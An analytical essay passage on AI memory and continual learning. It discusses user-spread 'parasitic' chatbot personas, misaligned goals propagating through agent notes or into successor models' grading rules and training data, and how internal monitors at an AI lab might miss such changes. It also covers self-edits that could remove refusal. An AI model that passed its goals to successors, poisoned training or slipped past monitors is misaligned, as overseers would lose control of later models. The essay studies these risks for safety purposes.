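Adele Lopez described a stranger version of this in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts belonging to people who believed they had awakened a personality in a chatbot, usually GPT‑4o. Many of these personas shared an interest in spirals, consciousness and the rights of AI. Their users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to call up similar personas for other people, and "spores", longer files meant to recreate one particular persona. One user, quoted in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, joked that people had become "copy and paste bots". Users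 also moved some personas to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

Official memory doesn't seem to have been necessary. Some users credited ChatGPT's ability to recall past chats, but OpenAI added that feature on 10 April 2025, and the surge that Lopez found had begun at the start of the month. Lopez suspects that a model update in late March caused it. Lopez also tried a few of the seeds on a later model, ChatGPT 5, and they produced the right sort of persona about half the time.

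Freezing the weights doesn't protect against a prompt like this, and may even help it. If the model stays the same, a prompt that brings out a certain persona today will probably do so tomorrow, so users can refine it and share it with some confidence. Changing the model can stop the prompt from working. Lopez saw the phenomenon subside in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT‑4o for a few days, although new cases continued to appear.

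This evidence is anecdotal, and Lopez acknowledges that it is still unclear what exactly the accounts show. People who post about an awakened chatbot are easy to find, but those who tried a seed once and lost interest leave no record, so nobody can calculate how often a seed works. Public posts also seldom show whether the user or the chatbot had the idea first. When a user asks for a mystical companion and then advertises it, the persona and its spread are mostly the user's doing, and many of the users Lopez studied were already interested in mysticism.

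One commenter objected to the word "parasitic" on similar grounds. If users sincerely believe a sentient being needs their help, they will post on its behalf, just as members of a religion spread its scriptures because they think them true. An explanation would then have to cover why people find the claims believable. Lopez replied that a persona can be harmful even if the people who spread it mean well, and that users were partly motivated by flattery about their special role. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, observes that most writing on the subject has been descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict.

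Neither side's account requires a persona to have reflected on its trained goals. Still, the cases show that text from one session can shape many others through people who want to keep it, and a sound conclusion could spread the same way. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a possible next step that doesn't need people. In this scenario, which it credits to the writer Egg Syntax, an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents that load them.

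### What enters the next model

Every frozen model eventually gets a successor, which developers train partly on internet text, including a growing amount written by earlier models. Lopez found that many of the personas' manifestos were explicitly meant to get their ideas into later models' training data, and recommended that developers filter such material out. Lopez reports no evidence that the manifestos influenced later models. A few thousand posts make up a tiny part of a training set, and developers heavily adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from the internet.

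*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* cites research showing that models can also pass behavioural traits to one another through hidden signals in training data, so a developer who trains a successor on an older model's answers might pass on a trait that no reader would notice in them. A conclusion reached in a single chat would seldom transfer this way, because the chat would be one among millions, but a view that the old weights produce repeatedly would be more likely to, since it would appear throughout the data.

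An AI that works on its successor can pass on a change in its goals more directly. Suppose a coding agent at an AI company is writing the rules graders will use to score the next model's answers. If it has concluded that approval is the wrong target, it can write rules that penalise flattery. The agent's own weights never change and its session ends, but the next model is trained using those rules. The agent could just as easily write a mistaken principle into them.

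This kind of work is now routine. According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates with people in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic says it is not fully autonomous in any part the company measured.

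The 26% figure measures who does the work, not who decides what the next model should value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. People at Anthropic still decide what to build. The risk lies in the many small choices they delegate to Claude, such as which examples to discard from a dataset or how to word a grading rule.

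Anthropic checks these choices mostly with software. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that a monitor screened every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions that month, or one in 47,000. According to Mint, a second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those go to people. An odd grading rule with a plausible justification is unlikely to stand out, though the system may well be picking the right 50. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human code review has become the company's bottleneck, which creates pressure to review less code.

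None of these sources describes a model that used such work to pass its own values to a successor. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures of how far companies have automated AI research and whether people's ability to oversee it is keeping pace. In a companion post of the same name, they warn that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of future systems. Without such measurements, outsiders have little way to tell whether the absence of known cases is reassuring.

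### What statelessness would take

Frozen weights by themselves stop an AI from rewriting the model it runs on, which is a substantial protection. A session can leave behind only text or other artefacts, which affect only the sessions that encounter them and which people can delete if they find them. The model that reads these artefacts also remains unchanged. In the 100-session experiment, two goals failed because a later session with ordinary motives recognised them as wrong. If the first session had been able to change the shared weights, later sessions might have lost the judgement they needed to object.

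To make a deployment fully stateless, an operator would have to start every task in a fresh copy of the workspace and delete it afterwards. Engineers would have to ensure that no two agents could write to and read from the same service, including services that nobody designed for communication. That is hard to guarantee, since OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents that used the board. The developer would also have to keep unreviewed model output out of the next model's training. Stopping users from saving text is neither practical nor reasonable, though a provider could watch for the same unusual prompt appearing in many accounts.

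Even then, an agent's finished work has to leave the workspace to be useful. Somebody must decide which parts to keep, so keeping a working agent completely stateless means reviewing everything it produces. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* suggests adding a second check just before a later agent acts. The agent, or a permission system around it, would check whether the current task justifies the action and treat any inherited instruction as a claim to reconsider. The proposal is untested, and an agent that second-guesses all of its notes would get less use from them.

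A leaky barrier can still be useful. Each of these routes works only if something else happens, such as an agent opening the right file, a stranger pasting a prompt, or a developer training on the wrong text. Only a small minority of OpenAI's agents ever used the board. Lowering the odds that a goal passes from one session to another can also stop it from spreading. Suppose each session holding a bad goal leaves one note with five chances to influence a later session, and every session it influences does the same. At the rates in the self-propagation experiment, each session would pass the goal to about 3.6 others with ordinary memory, 1.7 with an auditor and 0.55 without memory tools. The goal would spread in the first two cases and die out in the third.

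The researchers chose their prompts to make the goal carry over and did not test whether the second session would write its own notes, so these figures are not forecasts. The result also depends on how long a note lasts. With ten chances instead of five, the last figure rises to 1.1 and the goal spreads even without memory tools. A forgotten file in a busy project could have hundreds. Deleting old workspaces may therefore help as much as switching off the memory feature.

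Slower spread also gives people time to notice, but they have to look in the right place. If agents have an official memory, an operator can look there for most of what the agents want later sessions to read. Otherwise, that material may be in a handover document among thousands of ordinary files, and possibly only another agent will find it.

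## What it costs to withhold memory and continual learning

An agent would be safer in some ways but much less useful if its operator wiped every workspace and switched off every memory feature. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd compares such an agent to a person with severe anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge but cannot form new memories. That person could do simple office tasks by following written instructions, but few employers would hire them for harder work, because almost every job has details that people learn by doing it.

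### Paying for the same answer again

Data entry gets easier with practice. A new clerk soon notices which errors keep coming up, and a supervisor can help with a single remark, such as that two fields are easy to reverse. If the clerk forgets everything overnight, the supervisor has to put every such remark into the written instructions. Developers do much the same for agents when they write longer prompts or prepare training examples by hand. Herd reports having heard that this is as maddening as supervising that clerk would be.

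Forgetting also wastes computation. Suppose an agent uses 200,000 tokens to work out how a company's software fits together, and could record the answer in a 500-token note. Over 1,000 sessions, an agent without the note uses 200 million tokens on the problem, while one that loads the note each time uses about 700,000. If an agent finds the answer only four times in five, the one without the note also fails in about 200 of those sessions.

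These invented figures also show when human review is worth paying for. At $5 per million tokens, the note saves about $1,000, which easily covers 20 minutes of a reviewer's time. If only one user's assistant needs the note, and only ten times, it saves about $9, less than the review costs. Companies are therefore most tempted to skip review for private memories, where a mistake affects the fewest people.

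Another reason long tasks need memory is that an agent has to know which parts it has finished. In 2025, Herd suspected that the tasks METR uses to measure how long a job AI can complete might happen to need little memory. If so, rapid progress on those tasks would overstate how well agents cope with jobs that last for months.

Measured gains are smaller than one might expect from this argument. In the SEABENCH experiments, self-revising agents completed about a third more test tasks than fixed ones, but they also had more safety failures. In another study described earlier, the effect of memory was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. However, short benchmark tasks give an agent little to learn, so they may understate how much memory would help an agent that spends a year at the same company.

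### What companies sell

Most commercial AI systems with lasting memory store it as text. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Knoche calls memory features standard in Claude and ChatGPT. When OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats in April 2025, a commenter on Herd's post wondered whether the company was lightly retraining a model for each user. Another commenter thought this was almost certainly untrue. If each user had a separate model, OpenAI could send that user's requests only to machines holding its weights, rather than to any free machine.

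The first commenter came to agree after users probed the feature. ChatGPT recalled details from earlier chats either fully or not at all, which suggested that it was retrieving passages and reading a written summary of the user. The commenter also saw no large benefit from the feature.

Developers of other products can buy memory as an add-on. Mem0, a San Francisco company, sells software that stores information from users' interactions, resolves contradictions and retrieves what seems relevant. According to The Tech Portal's *Mem0 raises $24Mn to build memory layer for forgetful AI agents* (2025), the company reported that calls to its service rose from 35 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 186 million in the third. These figures measure demand, not how much the memory helped.

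Trajectory, a company with 18 employees, sells a service that retrains open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). A customer connects a model to its own product and collects feedback, which Trajectory uses to update the model's weights. Harvey and Rogo use the service to bring models closer to the standard of experienced lawyers and financial analysts. *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, a UA.News article based on a TechCrunch report, gives the company's valuation as $300 million. Inc. Russia reports that the developers compare untrained base models to brilliant graduates in their first job, in an economy that prefers specialists with 30 years' experience.

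AI Engineer's company profile *Trajectory* explains that the company's customers choose which data enters training and put each update through their own tests and approval process before using it. Co-founder Michael Elabd argues that this makes the service safer than letting AI systems improve themselves. He has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the service does show that a company can buy lasting improvement without letting the model decide what to keep.

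The customer's approval is only as reliable as its tests. Al Jazeera's *ذكاء اصطناعي يتعلم من أخطائه يوميا.. رهان وادي السيليكون الجديد*, relaying a WIRED report, describes Trajectory's work for Decagon, which makes customer-service agents. Trajectory used cases that the agent couldn't resolve and had passed to a person. Training on such cases might teach an agent to solve more problems, but it might also teach it to give unjustified refunds, as the simulated agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment learned to do. Decagon would notice only if somebody had thought to test for it. Unlike code, which either runs or fails, many kinds of work have no clear standard of success.

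### How close lasting weight change is

At Cursor and Trajectory, engineers run the training and people decide what it rewards. It is harder to build a model whose weights retain what it learns from one user's working day, partly because new learning disrupts what the model learned before.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3 models on invented facts, one after another. After 20 more facts, models that had learned an earlier fact as a bare statement answered only 1% of questions about it correctly, while models that had learned it from varied study material answered 46% correctly. New facts interfered with the older ones but did not completely erase them. With bare statements, 70% of the wrong answers about a forgotten fact contained the fact the model had learned most recently.

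When the researchers put a forgotten fact from the study material back into the prompt, accuracy on questions about it rose to between 77% and 80%. None of the remedies they tried let the model keep recalling earlier facts, and they concluded that the context window is more reliable than the weights for facts that must last. Habits may behave differently from facts, so we can't infer from this result how long an assistant trained to stop flattering people would stay frank.

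Other researchers are building models with parts designed to change during use. Knoche describes Titans, a Google design with a small memory network that updates its weights as it reads, especially when the text is surprising. A later design, Hope, lets more of the model change, with some parts changing faster than others. In one test, a model with this kind of memory learned two rare languages one after the other and kept almost all of what it had learned of the first. But the largest Titans model had 760 million parameters and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion, both small by current standards. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, has mentioned Titans as a possible addition to future Gemini models.

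A model can also change its weights during use without keeping the change. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes a method by Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues that compresses a long text into a model's weights as the model reads it. An operator could discard the altered weights when the session ends, and the model would start the next session without what it had learned. A conclusion lasts only if the operator saves the part of the system that holds it, whether that part is the weights or something else.

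Separate weights for each user would also be expensive to run, so Knoche expects lasting weight updates to appear first where many people can share them, or where a company pays for a model that keeps learning its code and documents. An expensive custom model could still be worth buying, since companies already pay more than $200,000 a year for a senior engineer.

### A model that edited its own weights

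In November 2026, two groups reported that language models could edit weights directly, without the usual training. In the first, Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT reportedly had GPT‑6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised that model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1% (Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model could do this to itself.

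In a partial precedent, *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training material, but ordinary training then changed the weights. Fan and colleagues blocked training altogether. They gave Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, its own graded answers to practice maths problems and a programming workspace where it could read and change its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times and compare its answers to the same problems with and without an edit.

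In one session, the model saw that 80.5% of its answers had hit the length limit, while 96% of those it finished were right. It compared its internal activity during 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and found a direction *u* that separated the two groups. It then weakened that direction by 5% in two of its weight matrices:

*W* ← *W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*

Here *W* is one of the matrices and *u* is a vector of length 1. The researchers supplied a function for this kind of edit, but the model chose the direction, location and strength. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

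In a later set of eight sessions, software tested each proposed edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit increased one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, which raised accuracy to 63.8%.

The edited model finished more answers before reaching the limit, but it probably didn't know more mathematics. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times and never answered. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, although Fan and colleagues describe the model in use as only getting better.

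They ran the same experiment on smaller models from the same family. They also had a model of each size try to repair a copy of itself that they had damaged with random noise. The table shows the results without the software check.

| Model size | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Solved nothing after its edits, then withdrew them | Stayed at 0% |
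| 9 billion | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | Stayed at 0% |
| 27 billion | Rose from 57.2% to 58.3% | Rose from 0% to 33.0% |

The largest model correctly identified the damaged matrix, but it also trimmed 19 undamaged ones, which undid much of the repair. When Fan and colleagues applied only its change to the damaged matrix, accuracy recovered to 55.0%, close to the original model's 58.5%.

The evidence comes from one family of models and mostly from maths problems. Outside reviewers had not yet assessed the paper, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November. Fan and colleagues did not test whether the edited models were still safe. They ask that developers evaluate every self-made model "for safety as well as for the task" and that a person confirm it before anyone uses it.

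They also point out that each edit is code, which people can read and reverse. But a reviewer can't tell from code that weakens a direction what else the model uses that direction for. They cite an earlier paper reporting that a single direction mediates refusal in language models, so an edit of this form could make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. A reviewer would also need to test the edited model.

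No model in these experiments evaluated whether solving maths problems was the right goal. The method also relied on problems with known answers, and there is no answer key for whether an assistant should care more about honesty or approval. Still, the work suggests that a model can turn a written diagnosis into changed weights without a training team. This requires access to the weights, which people who download an open-weight model have and users of Claude or ChatGPT don't. The sessions with the largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor.

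### Whether notes are enough

Companies would have little reason to want any of this if text could hold most of what an agent needs to learn. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay argues that it can. After each task, the agent would write short memories that it always loads and longer documentation that it looks up when needed. HunterJay is fairly confident of this, and notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the idea on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

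Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of memories from each, it fills the other half in 50 days. HunterJay considers that rate very high, since most memories could point to a longer document. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last more than a year. By then, the developer would probably have released a better model, which could take over the memories and shorten them.

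Raw experience would fill the context window much faster. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, a million tokens holds at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and ten million holds about six hours. Text and audio take less room, so 40 million tokens might hold several months. An agent with today's limits therefore has to summarise, even though raw transcripts usually did less harm than notes in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

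When a new model comes out, a company can keep using its notes, but it would have to train custom weights again. This also means that a bad note can outlive the model that wrote it, as seen in the self-propagation experiments.

Agents could also get better at taking notes. An older essay, *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, objected that a model couldn't edit or delete entries in its external memory, so a finished item would stay on its to-do list forever. Agents now routinely edit their own files. HunterJay proposes going further by training a model to take notes and rewarding it based on how well later copies perform with them. About one task in ten would be unrelated to the notes, to teach the model when to ignore them. That might reduce the failures Liang and colleagues found, in which agents turned a remark about one job into a standing rule.

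The proposal also penalises long notes, and HunterJay accepts that this could make them dense and hard to read. A developer might then lose the main safety advantage of text over weights. The reward would not favour notes that people can check unless the developer added a measure of how easy they are to check. HunterJay had not tested the idea.

Steven Byrnes thinks a model cannot do the most important kind of learning through notes. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines a model whose training text contains nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Someone puts linear algebra textbooks into its context window and asks it to make further progress in the subject. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

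Byrnes's reason is that a model processes its context through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token. Some ideas in linear algebra build on others in a long chain. If none of them is already in the weights, the model has to rebuild the whole chain on every pass, and Byrnes thinks it would run out of layers. Notes don't help, in his view, because they are more text that the model must understand from scratch. A human student can use her notes because studying has changed her brain.

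A commenter replied that the model can write down an insight it reaches in its last layers, and the next pass can start from what it wrote. With enough training, the model might learn to write explanations that suit it and to try another when one fails. The commenter agreed that models at the time would fail Byrnes's test, but doubted that automating AI research requires inventing a subject as deep as linear algebra. Another reader found the argument about layers convincing and expected squeezing so much learning into so few steps to be very inefficient.

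Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. He offers indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars companies spend each year on training data and the trouble models have with unusual private code. The Qwen3 experiment favours text for remembering facts, but it didn't test learning new concepts, which is what Byrnes is talking about. In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) argue that learning has to move into the weights because the working memory a model needs grows with the length of its context and can soon exceed the memory its weights take up. They work for Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure, and may benefit if customers agree.

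HunterJay and Byrnes could each be right about a different kind of work. An agent that handles invoices mostly needs to know how one company does things, and text can record that, but founding a new branch of mathematics may require an agent to change more deeply. Byrnes doubts that language models could keep inventing new fields without human help even if their weights did change.

Text memory doesn't prevent an AI's reflection from durably changing its goals, but it meets much of the commercial demand in a form that people can read, limit and delete. A developer who wants human review therefore gives up less by choosing text memory than by withholding memory altogether.

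### What competition forces on developers

The argument that competition makes the gap impossible to keep is convincing for stateless deployment, since a company whose agent forgets its customers' procedures will lose business to one whose agent remembers them. It is less convincing for conclusions about goals. A law firm will pay for a model that analyses contracts better, but has no obvious reason to pay for one that might decide contract analysis is a mistake. However, learning to do a task better is hard to separate from learning that changes goals, as with Herd's agent that changes its mind about who counts as a person.

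The pressure to allow unrestricted weight updates depends on how much more capable they make agents. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes it as somewhat unlikely that AI companies will release agents whose weights can change without limit and in ways nobody can read, especially if storing what agents learn as text is good enough for most office work. But it predicts that open-weight versions will appear once the technique is common. If those were much more capable, companies that had held back might follow. Current evidence suggests they would not be, because the best published self-edit mainly helped a model finish its answers, and facts stored in the weights faded faster than facts in a prompt could.

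A provider cannot force people who download a model to run it without memory. But it controls its own service, and a few thousand self-editing models on private machines would not change the assistant that hundreds of millions of people use. Companies sometimes accept commercial losses for safety, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the release of GPT‑6.1 Astra. That decision was about faults found in one model, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would give up a popular memory feature over a more general worry.

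The pressure to allow continual learning may be greatest inside AI laboratories. If Byrnes is right that new fields of knowledge require weight updates, agents doing research, including research on AI, would benefit most from them. The scenario in which companies keep such agents mostly in-house assumes that regulators don't object to a wide difference between the systems a company uses and those it sells. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not cover these agents.

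A rule could instead require a new check whenever a system changes, wherever it runs. The Rio Times points out that a self-edited model is no longer the version that passed review. Regulators would still have to decide which changes count, and the number of altered weights would be a poor guide. GPT‑6 Astra changed fewer than two in 10,000 of the small model's weights and made that model's score six times as high. A text memory can change an agent's behaviour without altering any weights. The rule would therefore have to depend on how the system behaves after a change, and someone would have to test that behaviour each time.
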